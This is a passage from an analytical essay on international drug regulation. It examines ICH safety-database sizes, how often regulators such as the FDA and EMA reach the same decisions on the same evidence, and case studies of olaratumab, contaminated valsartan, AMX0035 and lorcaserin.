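E1 itself gives the 3 per cent figure for the one-year group. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But a drug with a risk of 0.2 per cent would harm 2,000 of every million people who took it, and a database of 1,500 patients with no cases of harm couldn't rule that out. The one-year figure matters most for harms that build up slowly. If a drug injures one patient in 100, but only after ten months, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 long-term patients will be affected.

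Rarer harms will usually be missing from the dossier. If a harm affects one person in 5,000, the chance that a database of 1,500 people contains at least one case is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^1,500, or 26 per cent. That chance is the same whether one regulator or all of ICH's members read the dossier. Five separate databases of that size would have a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one case between them.

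That improvement would require 7,500 participants instead of 1,500, and the extra 6,000 would all be taking a drug whose safety is still uncertain. The regulators would also have to tell one another what they found, because each database alone still has only a 26 per cent chance of containing a case. A single shared database of 7,500 people would be as likely to contain a case as the separate databases combined. Another advantage of separate trials is that they can differ in their patients, doctors and methods, so a flaw in one design need not affect the rest.

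A case in the database may still go unrecognised. One case of sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult may be enough to alarm a reviewer, because it hardly ever happens otherwise, but one heart attack in a 65-year-old means very little. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, calculated how many people a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled risk. For an event that normally affects one person in 1,000, it would need 23,511 in each arm, and for one in 5,000, 117,697. Even five E1 databases combined would include far fewer people than either trial.

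Duijnhoven and colleagues think E1 requires too few long-term patients and suggest 1,000 to 1,500. They also recognise that trials large enough to establish long-term safety would be expensive and could delay new drugs, and that studies after approval may suit the purpose better. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) likewise acknowledges that no database before approval can be large enough to detect every safety problem. The FDA does interpret E1 more strictly in one respect. It wants E1's 1,500 people to come only from studies that gave repeated doses, because harm to the liver or blood often doesn't appear after a single dose.

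The number of people studied varies widely between actual dossiers. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues examined 498 new medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A database of 333 people has only a 6 per cent chance of including a case of a harm that affects one in 5,000. E1 doesn't cover many of these drugs, and patients with a rare and serious disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty. Reviewers also learn little from the six-month and one-year figures about drugs that patients take briefly but that may cause harm years later. One example is Picato, a skin gel that left the EU market in 2020 because of a link to skin cancer.

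Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of ordinary long-term medicines falling short of E1 rose from 20 per cent in the previous decade to 46 per cent. Most of that rise comes from missing information. Public assessment reports gave no usable six-month figure for 57 of the 154 medicines, compared with six of 84 in the earlier study. Neither study counted these medicines as meeting the guideline. Among medicines with a known figure, the share falling short rose only from about 12 to 16 per cent.

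### Refusals and requests for more data

The model treats a bad drug as caught if at least one regulator refuses it. In practice, a drug refused in Canada may still go on sale in Australia. The refusal is a warning that the Australian agency can investigate or ignore.

Regulators also refuse good drugs by mistake, so patients would lose more of them if any one agency's refusal blocked a drug everywhere. If each of five regulators wrongly refused 10 per cent of good drugs, and their errors were unrelated, 41 per cent of good drugs would receive at least one refusal and be lost to patients everywhere. It makes more sense for an agency to respond to a foreign refusal by examining the drug more closely. Australia, for example, excludes such drugs from its short review routes but still allows a full application. To examine the drug properly, the agency needs to know why the other one refused it.

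The formula also treats the evidence as fixed, whereas reviewers can ask for more. E1 lists several reasons to require a larger or longer study: animal tests or similar drugs may suggest a late-developing harm, the benefit may be small or uncertain, or the drug may add to a risk already common among the patients. One agency's request can help all the others, since the sponsor will often include the new results in its other applications. An extra reviewer can therefore reduce q as well as catch judgement errors. But reviewers need some reason for suspicion before they ask for more evidence, and the most dangerous evidence errors don't provide one.

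Whether a mistake is an evidence error or a judgement error can depend on how much of the trial data an agency receives. If a sponsor's summary hides a problem that is visible in individual patients' records, an agency that receives only the summary can't be blamed for missing it, but an agency that has those records can find it. Better access to the same trials therefore turns some evidence errors into judgement errors, which extra reviewers can catch.

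Nobody knows the values of q and r for drug review. Comparing the decisions of agencies that received the same dossier gives some indication of r, because reviewers who misread evidence in different ways will sometimes disagree. The comparison reveals much less about q, because agencies will tend to agree when the dossier misleads all their reviewers.

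## How often regulators with the same dossier disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between regulators by concordance, the share of cases in which two of them reach the same decision. The best-known figure comes from a 2019 study by Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the FDA and the EMA. They compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs from 2014 to 2016, working mostly from the agencies' published reviews. The first decisions matched in 91 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 98 per cent after sponsors had resubmitted some applications and asked for others to be re-examined, according to a legal summary by Paquet.

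The FDA and the EMA first reached different decisions on about ten drugs. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and later approved all eight. The EMA at first declined one cancer drug that the FDA approved, and later approved it. The agencies continued to disagree on only two drugs, a fertility drug and a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

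Most of the FDA's changes of mind resulted from a difference in procedure. When European reviewers find a gap in an application, they can pause the review while the sponsor supplies the missing data. The FDA more often refused the application at the end of its review, and the sponsor then added data and applied again. In most of these cases, the EMA had already received the same data during its first review. Because the two agencies had wanted much the same evidence, the 91 per cent figure probably understates how often their reviewers agreed.

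Kashoki and colleagues also noticed that the two agencies raised very similar questions about the same applications. This is partly reassuring, because good reviewers should spot the same problems. But reviewers who follow the same guidelines may also overlook the same problems, much as Knight and Leveson's students did.

Two agencies can also approve a drug on different terms. One may require the sponsor to confirm the benefit later, or approve the drug for fewer patients. When the FDA and the EMA differed in these ways, the most common reason was that they reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked, followed by their having received different clinical data. The EMA explains that sponsors more often applied to the FDA first, so by the time they applied in Europe they sometimes had another trial to submit or, particularly for cancer drugs, longer follow-up from the same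 one. With this extra data, the EMA was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or a broader use. In 25 cancer applications, the FDA granted accelerated approval, its main form of early authorisation on limited evidence, 12 times, while the EMA used its equivalents seven times.

Kühler, Bujar and colleagues, in *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances*, tried to separate differences in judgement from differences in data. They selected 52 drugs that both agencies had approved and whose sponsors had applied to both within 91 days, reasoning that little new evidence could have arrived in between. For 33 of these, the sponsor had asked both agencies to approve the same use, and the agencies approved the same use for 24 (73 per cent). For the other nine, the agencies had very similar files but approved the drug for different groups of patients.

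Those nine cases are better evidence of separate judgement than the overall approval figures. A narrower approval can keep a drug from the patients it is most likely to harm, yet it still counts as full agreement in those figures. Both agencies also changed sponsors' proposed uses in about four cases out of ten.

### Missing approvals and missing applications

Lists of approved drugs give a very different impression. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that, of the new drugs examined from 2013 to 2023, both agencies had approved 347, the FDA alone 185 and the EMA alone 42. Treated as a test of agreement, these figures would give a rate of 60 per cent.

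But an agency can't approve a drug if nobody applies. Companies often start with the United States, where prices are higher, and some apply in Europe much later or never. Of the 185 drugs with only FDA approval, 43 were approved in 2023, the last year of the study, so the EMA may have approved some of them since. European countries can also authorise certain drugs through national procedures, which don't appear in the EMA's lists. COVID-19 drugs and vaccines inflated the number of products with only EMA approval. They accounted for nine of the 42, largely because the FDA used emergency authorisations, which its lists of new drugs leave out.

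Kühler and colleagues checked the reasons for 33 such gaps among drugs approved between 2014 and 2016 and reported that none came from a rejection. This is hard to reconcile with the two lasting disagreements in the agencies' own study of the same years, though the two teams selected and classified drugs by different rules. In both studies, outright refusals explain very few of the gaps.

A larger study of rare diseases points the same way. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, followed 814 uses of drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. By the end of that period, 271 of them had no EMA authorisation. The reasons were as follows:

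| Why the use had no EMA authorisation at the end of 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| The EMA refused it | 9 |
| The sponsor withdrew its application | 11 |
| The authorisation had been withdrawn or suspended | 19 |
| The EMA authorised it later, by September 2025 | 30 |
| The sponsor had apparently never applied | 202 |

Ding and colleagues reached the last figure by elimination. It fits their finding that drugs from small companies were much less likely to reach Europe than drugs from large ones. Apart from the 202, there were 612 uses, and the EMA had at some point authorised 592 of them, or 97 per cent. That is close to the final figure in the agencies' own study, although every case here began with an FDA approval.

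Some missing applications may still hide a disagreement. A company that expects the EMA to reject its drug can avoid the expense and embarrassment by not applying, and one that has already applied can withdraw when the reviewers' questions suggest a refusal. Counting the 11 withdrawn applications as likely refusals would raise the number of disagreements from nine to 20. A list of approvals can't show how many of the 202 missing applications reflect a company's doubts about its evidence.

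### Four regulators and 36 cancer drugs

Most comparisons record only whether each agency approved a drug. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, also examined which evidence each agency had used. They started with 36 new cancer drugs, each for a particular use, that the FDA gave expedited approval between 2019 and 2023, before any other regulator had approved them. By January 2025, the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia's TGA 20 and Japan's PMDA 15. Two of the Australian approvals had no published review, which left 18 from the TGA to compare.

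Kim and colleagues gave each later approval a level from 1 to 6. They asked first whether the agency had also used an expedited route, and then whether it had relied on the same pivotal trials as the FDA. If the trials were the same, they compared three parts of the analysis:

1. The primary endpoint is the main measure of success, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink.
2. The target population is the group of patients whose results the agency used as the basis for approval.
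3. The data cut-off is the date after which new results no longer enter the analysis.

| Level | Approval route | Same pivotal trials as the FDA? | Same analysis? | EMA | TGA | PMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expedited | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Expedited | Yes | No | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Expedited | No | Not compared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Standard | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Standard | Yes | No | 4 | 3 | 9 |
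| 6 | Standard | No | Not compared | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In 51 of the 61 approvals (84 per cent), the later agency relied on the same pivotal trials as the FDA. Many of the other 10 approvals came after the sponsor had finished a larger confirmatory trial, which the FDA also used to convert its early approval into a standard one.

When the EMA and the FDA assessed the same trial, they used different data cut-offs in 21 of 24 cases. The EMA usually had later results, by a median of 193 days in the detailed findings (136 in the abstract). Kim and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the EMA's emphasis on mature evidence. The longer European review could also explain much of the difference. For drugs that the EMA also approved by an expedited route, sponsors applied in Europe a median of 27 days after applying to the FDA, but the European review took 419 days and the American one 214. During those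 extra months, patients remained in the trial and the sponsor could submit new results.

European reviewers often saw about six more months of follow-up. They might have learned that tumours had started growing again, or that a side effect had become more common. But the extra time couldn't fix a weakness in the trial's design, such as the lack of a comparison group.

The EMA also used a different population from the FDA in 16 of the 24 cases, and a broader one in 11 of those 16. In Japan, the population differed in 8 of 11 cases because the PMDA used analyses restricted to Japan, usually of patients in the same trial.

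The primary endpoint almost always matched across agencies, which is the most important result for independence because of the kind of trials involved. Of the 39 pivotal trials behind the FDA's approvals, 34 had no comparison group and 38 included fewer than 200 patients in the main analysis. All 39 used a surrogate endpoint, usually the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Shrinkage doesn't always mean patients live longer. If it proves a poor guide to survival for one of these drugs, every agency that accepted the endpoint will have made the same evidence error, even if they used different cut-off dates or counted different patients.

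The scale is less useful for measuring how strongly the agencies disagreed. Japan had only one approval in the first three levels, but its conditional route is open to a narrower range of drugs than the American one. Japanese reviewers may therefore have had to use the standard route for drugs they judged much as the FDA did. Even at Level 5, which Kim and colleagues call "substantial divergence", both agencies may have read the same trial and decided to approve the drug.

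The scale has no level for a refusal. Kim and colleagues couldn't distinguish drugs an agency had refused from those it was still reviewing or had never received, so they left all of them out. The scale can therefore show that the EMA used a later cut-off date, but not that it rejected the drug.

Australia's results show another problem with treating agreement as evidence of independence. The TGA matched the FDA completely in five cases, far more often than the other regulators did. Kim and colleagues think these cases are consistent with Australian reviewers relying directly on the FDA's documents. If so, Australia had the highest agreement because it did the least separate work. These five reviews took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the TGA's other reviews.

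The same trial can be reported differently in two dossiers. Craven (2025), in *Study: Sponsors often submit different clinical evidence to FDA, EMA*, describes work by Elsallab and colleagues on 20 applications for cell and gene therapies submitted to both the FDA and the EMA. The applications had 20 trials in common, but the clinical evidence was the same for only four of them. The number of patients differed in 13 trials, by more than 10 per cent in eight of these. The main result differed in 13 of the 19 trials where the researchers could compare it. For four trials, the EMA received a comparison with other patients or treatments that the FDA did not.

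Elsallab and colleagues couldn't see the correspondence between the sponsors and the agencies, so they couldn't explain every difference. Later filing and different requirements probably account for many of them. Cell and gene therapies are also unusual products, often tested in so few patients that adding a handful can change a result by more than 10 per cent. Still, regulators who review "the same trial" may be looking at versions of its data from different dates. Their evidence would then be slightly more varied than if they shared a single dossier, though less varied than if they reviewed separate trials.

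### Requests for priority status

Regulators disagree much more often about drugs at an early stage. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme and the EMA's PRIME scheme both give sponsors extra advice and attention if early results suggest that a drug could meet a serious medical need. Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Global Development?*, examined 151 drugs whose sponsors had applied to both programmes by the end of 2020. Both agencies accepted 42 of the drugs, and both turned down another 51, counting withdrawn requests as rejections. They disagreed on the other 58, or 38 per cent.

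Hanaizi and colleagues worked for the two agencies and could read the internal files, so they could check whether each agency had received the same data. They sorted the 58 disagreements by cause:

| Main reason for the different decisions | Number of drugs |
|---|---|
| The agencies received different data | 7 |
| The programmes had different rules | 13 |
| Different treatments were already available in each region | 4 |
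| The agencies interpreted the same data differently | 34 |

The 13 disagreements over rules are poor evidence about scientific judgement. In ten of them, the EMA turned down a drug because its development was already too advanced for PRIME. But in the 34 cases in the last row, the agencies disagreed despite having the same data. The EMA refused the drug in 23 of these cases and the FDA in 11. All seven cancer drugs among the 34 received American but not European status. Reviewers differed over whether there were enough data, whether the early results were strong enough, and whether the endpoint mattered to patients.

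These 34 cases are the clearest evidence in any of the comparisons that the two agencies can interpret the same data differently. They make up 23 per cent of the drugs submitted to both programmes. That figure isn't an estimate of r, the chance that a reviewer with sound evidence wrongly approves a bad drug. Early results are limited, so two careful reviewers can reasonably disagree about them, and a mistake does less harm because the drug isn't going on sale yet.

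The two agencies usually have less to disagree about by the time a company applies for approval. Much of their agreement at that stage may come from the company's earlier selection of drugs and from the advice both agencies gave it on its trials.

### Applications that failed in Canada

Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, started instead with drugs that one regulator had not approved. Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257 of them. It rejected two, and sponsors withdrew 13 others, usually after the agency had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Health Canada later approved one of the withdrawn drugs after a second application.

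The FDA had approved seven of these 15 drugs. The EMA had approved six and rejected two, and sponsors had withdrawn another two from its review. Lexchin compared the evidence in the agencies' public summaries, such as the number and design of the main trials and the kinds of patients in them. Health Canada and the FDA had considered similar evidence for four of the seven drugs that the FDA approved. Health Canada and the EMA had considered similar evidence for five drugs but reached different outcomes on two of them.

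Lexchin concludes that differences in data, timing and proposed use can't fully explain the different decisions, and that regulators' cultures probably play a part. He therefore warns against calls for Canada to accept foreign approvals automatically. The four American and two European cases support the view that Health Canada sometimes judges for itself, but they are few, and he could compare only the main features of the evidence. One agency may have had patient-level data or answers from the sponsor that the summaries didn't mention.

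The comparison with the FDA was also biased toward disagreement. When Lexchin did his research, the FDA didn't report which applications it had rejected. Eight of the 15 drugs were missing from its website, and he couldn't tell whether the agency had refused them or never received them. He therefore couldn't identify drugs that the FDA and Health Canada had both turned down, so the only cases he could compare were disagreements.

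An older result that Lexchin cites has a similar problem. Of 37 drugs with new mechanisms that Europe or Canada had approved first, the FDA had initially rejected 12 for safety reasons, almost a third and a much higher rate of disagreement than in the study of 107 applications. A drug that the FDA initially rejects is more likely to reach another market first, so a sample of drugs approved first abroad will contain unusually many FDA rejections.

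### What high agreement can show

Two regulators that approve most applications will often agree by chance. Health Canada approved 94 per cent of the new drugs in Lexchin's study. If two regulators each approved 95 per cent of applications at random, they would both approve 90.25 per cent and both refuse 0.25 per cent, so they would agree on 90.5 per cent. The agencies' actual final agreement of 98 per cent is well above that, but their first-round agreement of 91 per cent might not be. By contrast, each agency granted priority status to roughly half the drugs that Hanaizi and colleagues examined, so random decisions would have matched about half the time, compared with the actual 62 per cent.

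FDA staff found 95 per cent agreement with the EMA on generic drug applications from 2017 to 2020, but they didn't check whether the agencies had received similar data.

A more serious difficulty is that five independent agencies should all approve a drug that clearly works and has mild side effects. Most drugs that reach the application stage are probably worth approving, so agreement will be high whether the agencies are good at catching bad drugs separately or tend to miss the same ones.

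The overall figure reveals little, as an example with 1,000 applications shows. In this example, 900 of the drugs are good and 100 are bad. Two regulators each approve 98 per cent of the good drugs and, when the evidence is sound, 10 per cent of the bad ones. Their errors of judgement are unrelated. In one version of the example, the evidence is never misleading. In the other, it misleads both regulators on half of the bad drugs.

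| | Evidence never misleads | Evidence misleads on half the bad drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance across all 1,000 applications | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Bad drugs that both regulators approve | 1 | About 50 |
| Share of the bad drugs approved by the first regulator that the second also approves | 10% | 92% |

Patients in the second case face about 50 times as many bad drugs that both regulators approved, yet concordance rises by less than one percentage point. A study of 107 applications has a margin of error of about four points, which is too large to distinguish the two cases. The measure in the last row could distinguish them, since it gives the share of drugs wrongly approved by one regulator that the other also approved.

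Agreement can also come from contact between the agencies. Zaide Frias, then head of the EMA's human medicines evaluation division, attributed the high agreement in the 2019 study to greater dialogue and cooperation since 2003, but said that the two agencies "evaluate applications independently of each other". The agencies' joint groups discuss subjects such as statistics and rare diseases but do not make decisions together, and the agencies can advise a sponsor in parallel before its trials begin. Reviewers may therefore agree in advance on what a convincing trial would look like and still reach their conclusions separately.

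It is even harder to say how much of the agreement comes from ICH. The EMA opened in 1995, five years after ICH began, so comparing its decisions with the FDA's cannot show how often regulators agreed before ICH. A researcher would have to compare the FDA's decisions in the 1980s with those of national agencies, such as Britain's and Germany's.

Lexchin cites a study of cancer drugs approved in Europe between 1995 and 2008, in which the FDA and the EMA differed in some way on 47 of 100 uses. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports high agreement on breast cancer drugs, especially since 2009. These studies measure different things, and over the same period the agencies began talking more often and sponsors ran more international trials. None of the comparisons described here separates the effect of those changes from the effect of ICH's guidelines. ICH's newer members may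 offer a better test. Brazil's regulator joined long after the founders, so a researcher could measure how often it agreed with the FDA before and after it joined, and compare that change with the change in a country that didn't join.

To find out whether regulators share errors, researchers would need to take drugs that later proved seriously harmful or ineffective and look up what each agency that reviewed them decided at the time. Several of the comparisons leave out these drugs or don't identify them. Ding and colleagues excluded uses that the FDA later withdrew, which were under 2 per cent of the total. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* began with 93 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval from the FDA, dropped the six that had since left the American market, and compared the rest with European decisions. Kim and colleagues counted each agency's first approval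 and didn't follow the drugs afterwards. These choices suited the questions the researchers were asking.

Lexchin's study comes closest to providing such cases. Two of the drugs that sponsors withdrew from review in Canada, a weight-loss drug and a treatment for multiple myeloma, had FDA approval at the time. Both later left the American market, one almost three years after the Canadian withdrawal and the other almost six. The EMA had also approved the myeloma drug. Health Canada's reviewers had found problems with both applications, so an additional review kept two drugs off the Canadian market. But Lexchin looked only at drugs that had failed to win approval in Canada. To learn how often Health Canada avoids other regulators' mistakes, he would also have needed to count the drugs that it approved along with other regulators and that later failed.

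## Failures that regulators shared and failures that one of them avoided

When a drug fails after approval, researchers can go back to the regulators' documents and ask which agencies were wrong about it and why. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic approved the cancer drug olaratumab and initially missed the contamination in batches of the blood pressure drug valsartan. The agencies disagreed about four other drugs, and some of the stricter decisions look wise in retrospect.

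### Olaratumab

Eli Lilly developed olaratumab (Lartruvo) for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a group of cancers that start in muscle, fat, blood vessels and similar tissue. Patients received it with doxorubicin, an older chemotherapy drug. In the trial behind the approvals, researchers randomly assigned 133 patients to the combination or to doxorubicin alone. Half the patients on the combination lived at least 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for those on doxorubicin alone. If olaratumab had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about three of every 10,000 such trials.

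The FDA approved olaratumab in October 2016 and the EU followed on 9 November. Both used expedited routes and relied on the same trial, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported. The agencies knew that the trial's 133 patients were very few, and they required Lilly to finish ANNOUNCE, a larger trial it had begun in 2015 that eventually enrolled 509 patients. The results of ANNOUNCE look very different from those of the small trial (EMA, 2019).

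| | Small trial: with olaratumab | Small trial: doxorubicin alone | ANNOUNCE: with olaratumab | ANNOUNCE: doxorubicin and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival (months) | 26.5 | 14.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died (months) | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

In ANNOUNCE, olaratumab made no meaningful difference to survival, and the cancer grew slightly sooner in patients who took it. Patients on doxorubicin alone lived about five months longer in ANNOUNCE than in the small trial. Nearly half of the original 12-month benefit may therefore have come from a comparison group that did unusually badly. Sarcoma includes dozens of cancers that grow at different speeds, so a random split of 133 people can easily put more of the slow-growing ones in one group. Doctors and patients in the small trial also knew who was receiving olaratumab, whereas ANNOUNCE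 used a placebo.

On 23 January 2019 the EMA advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug, and the FDA soon gave similar advice. Lilly then decided to withdraw it, according to BioCentury's *Lilly pulling Lartruvo after failure in confirmatory study*. In April the EMA recommended that the European Commission revoke the drug's conditional authorisation, the first time one had ended this way. ANNOUNCE revealed no new safety problems, so the main harm was that patients had spent time on a treatment that didn't help them, and health services had paid for it.

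This was mostly an evidence error. The trial's result was misleading, and rereading the dossier could not have supplied the missing patients. But the dossier did contain a hint. The trial's main measure of success was the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, rather than survival. On that measure, the drug's advantage was only two and a half months and statistically borderline. A sceptical reviewer could have asked how a drug that barely slowed the cancer had added a year of life.

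Both agencies took the risk. Waiting for ANNOUNCE would have delayed the drug by more than two years, and if the first result had been right, many patients would have died in the meantime. The mistake lasted about 27 months because the larger trial was already under way. It could have lasted much longer if Lilly had waited until after approval to start the trial.

### Valsartan and guideline M7

Valsartan was an old drug by 2018. Many companies sold generic versions, and they bought the active ingredient from a small number of factories. Around 2012 one of the largest suppliers, Zhejiang Huahai in China, changed its process to raise the yield. The change created a carcinogen called NDMA, which belongs to a family of chemicals known as nitrosamines. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains the chemistry, which runs roughly as follows:

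1. Part of the valsartan molecule is a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Chemists build the ring by reacting an earlier form of the molecule with an azide, a compound that contains three linked nitrogen atoms. The reaction takes place in a solvent called dimethylformamide.
2. Some azide is left over. It is poisonous and can explode, so the chemists add sodium nitrite and acid. Together these form nitrous acid, which destroys the azide.
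3. A little of the solvent breaks down in water and releases dimethylamine.
4. The nitrous acid reacts with the dimethylamine as well as with the azide: (CH₃)₂NH + HNO₂ → (CH₃)₂N–NO + H₂O. The product is NDMA, and traces of it remain in the valsartan.

In June 2018 a manufacturer reported NDMA contamination in its valsartan that no regulator had discovered. On 5 July the EMA began reviewing every valsartan medicine in the EU, and recalls followed in Europe, North America and Asia. The EMA soon extended the review to four related drugs with the same ring, and chemists found that other amines in the process could produce other nitrosamines in the same way.

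ICH already had a guideline, M7, finished in 2014, on impurities that can damage DNA. For most of them it accepts up to 1.5 micrograms a day over a lifetime, an amount that should cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. M7 also lists a "cohort of concern", a few chemical families so potent that this limit may not protect patients, including the family that nitrosamines belong to. A European guideline from before the factory's change had made the same exception. Toxicologists therefore knew that nitrosamines were dangerous, but under M7 each company had to work out which impurities its own process might create. According to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, nobody in the European network had recognised nitrosamines as possible impurities in this class of drugs.

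This mistake is harder to classify than the one over olaratumab. The dossiers contained no measurements of NDMA because nobody had looked for it, and in that sense the evidence misled everyone. But a description of the process would list both the nitrite and the solvent, and chemists have known since the nineteenth century that nitrites turn certain amines into nitrosamines. A reviewer who remembered that the solvent can release such an amine could have foreseen the problem, so this was not purely an evidence error.

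The oversight was at least partly a shared error of judgement, as when several of Knight and Leveson's programmers independently forgot the same special cases. Extra reviewers with the same training and guideline gave patients little protection. Separate dossiers wouldn't have helped much either, because companies in different countries were buying the ingredient from the same factory.

The danger to any one patient was small. An EMA presentation estimates that, in the worst case, a patient who took this supplier's most contaminated valsartan throughout the years its product contained nitrosamines would have a lifetime cancer risk 29.5 in 100,000 higher. This is about 30 times the increase that M7 accepts, but roughly half of all people develop cancer in their lifetime.

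Regulators then used M7 as the basis for new rules. In April 2019 the EMA's committee gave companies two years to check their processes for this class of drugs and to test for nitrosamines. In September it extended the search to all medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients, and in 2020 to biological medicines. For nitrosamines without toxicity data, the committee set a default limit of 18 nanograms a day, about one eightieth of M7's ordinary limit. The EU also suspended ranitidine, a heartburn drug that seems to form NDMA as it ages.

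The amendment to M7 came more slowly. ICH's Assembly took up an addendum on nitrosamines at its June 2024 meeting in Fukuoka, and GMP Publishing lists it among ICH's new areas of work. In July 2025 the EMA still described the addendum as a future development. The common guideline had left the same gap in every country that used it, but it also gave regulators a shared way to calculate safe limits once they knew about the problem, and they worked on those limits together.

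### AMX0035

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. The American company Amylyx combined two existing compounds into a treatment, AMX0035, and tested it in CENTAUR, a trial of 137 patients. After 24 weeks, patients who took the drug scored about 2.3 points better than the placebo group on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities such as speaking and walking. Their median survival was also five months longer, BioPharma Dive reported.

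Canada approved the drug with conditions in June 2022, and the United States gave it full approval that September, according to Citeline's *Bad News For Amylyx As EMA Upholds Rejection Of ALS Drug*. In March, the FDA's outside advisers had voted six to four that the evidence didn't show a benefit. After Amylyx submitted further analyses, they met again in September and voted seven to two in favour. At that meeting Amylyx said it would withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed.

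The EMA's committee recommended refusal on 22 June 2023 and confirmed it on 12 October after a re-examination. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Albrioza* (2023), which uses the drug's Canadian brand name, gives two main reasons: CENTAUR hadn't shown convincingly that the drug slowed the disease, and the survival results were unreliable because of how the researchers had collected and analysed them. The committee had consulted neurologists and patient representatives and heard from patient associations.

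In March 2024 Amylyx announced that the drug had done no better than placebo in PHOENIX, a 48-week trial with 664 patients. The company took the drug off the American and Canadian markets the following month.

The three agencies had largely the same evidence. In Citeline's *Amylyx To Appeal Against EMA Rejection Of ALS Drug Albrioza*, Amylyx complains that the same data had supported both North American approvals. The agencies' different decisions therefore came from judgement, but they may have disagreed less about the science than about how much proof to demand for a fatal disease.

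One positive trial can leave considerable doubt about whether a drug works, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one ALS drug in 20 works, that a trial detects a working drug 80 per cent of the time, and that a useless drug appears to work 2.5 per cent of the time. The chance that the drug works is then 63 per cent after one successful trial and 98 per cent after two. A 63 per cent chance may reasonably be enough for a patient who expects to die before the second trial ends, but not for a regulator that must protect future patients and the budgets that pay for their treatment.

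The refusal helped European patients only modestly. The drug's side effects were mostly digestive, and an EU approval in mid-2023 would probably have lasted less than a year. But American patients and insurers were paying a list price of about $158,000 a year for a treatment that didn't work.

### Lorcaserin

Lorcaserin, sold as Belviq, reduces appetite by acting on a serotonin receptor in the brain. The warning came from a two-year rat study, the kind of test ICH now lets some sponsors skip. In October 2010 the FDA refused to approve the drug, partly because of breast and brain tumours in the rats. It asked the sponsor, Arena, to account for every microscope slide and have the breast tumours classified again.

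The new reading found fewer cancers than the original one, according to The Pink Sheet's *Lorcaserin Advisory Committee Will Again Be Weighed Down By Safety Concerns* (2012). The FDA had wanted the human trials to rule out a 50 per cent increase in heart valve damage, and they still hadn't done so. Even so, the agency's advisers voted 18 to 4 for the drug in May 2012, with one abstention. The agency approved it the following month and required a large trial to check for heart problems.

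European reviewers considered the tumours at length in EMA's *Assessment report Belviq* (2013). They accepted the sponsor's explanation for the liver and thyroid tumours, which was that lorcaserin stimulates certain liver enzymes in rats. Tumours caused in this way have little relevance to people. The reviewers rejected the sponsor's explanation for the breast tumours, which was that the drug raised levels of the hormone prolactin, because the rise was much smaller than with drugs known to cause tumours in this way.

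The sponsor had no explanation for other tumours. Among male rats, four on the middle dose and five on the high dose developed squamous cell carcinomas, but none of those given the low dose or no drug did. Two rats on the middle dose and nine on the high dose developed malignant nerve sheath tumours.

The reviewers also doubted that patients would receive much less of the drug than the affected rats had. Brain tumours increased at the two higher doses but not at the lowest. One method of estimating drug levels in the brain suggested that rats on the lowest dose had 67 times as much lorcaserin there as patients would. Another method, based on levels in the blood, gave a ratio of 3.4. Nobody knew which was right, so the safety margin could have been large or very small.

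In January 2013 the EMA's committee concluded that it couldn't approve lorcaserin at that point. It considered the weight loss modest and was also worried about psychiatric effects and heart valves. The report mentions a concern that this would be the first time tumour findings had led to action against a drug that doesn't damage DNA. Abraham and Reed had warned that past leniency could become a standard in this way, but the committee kept its objection. Arena withdrew the application on 3 May 2013, according to EMA's *Withdrawal of the marketing authorisation application for Belviq (lorcaserin)* (2013). PMLive's *Arena pulls obesity drug Belviq application in EU* reports that an Arena executive told investors the company couldn't resolve the objections about the animal studies in time.

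Canada's review ended similarly. Eisai, which had taken over the drug, applied there in September 2016 with the same three main trials and cancelled its application in February 2018. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Lorcaserin hydrochloride* mentions open questions about the data that would have prevented approval, but doesn't describe them.

Meanwhile, 12,000 people had joined the trial that the FDA required. They took lorcaserin or a placebo, and researchers followed them for a median of three years and three months. The drug didn't increase heart attacks or strokes, but 462 people who took it developed cancer (7.7 per cent), compared with 423 on placebo (7.1 per cent), according to FDA (2020). The difference appeared only after the first months and grew with longer treatment. On 13 February 2020 the FDA announced that it had asked Eisai to withdraw the drug, and FDA's *Eisai,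 Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Two New Drug Application for BELVIQ* (2020) made the withdrawal formal in September. By the time of the FDA's request, the drug had been available to American patients for almost seven years, but not to European ones.

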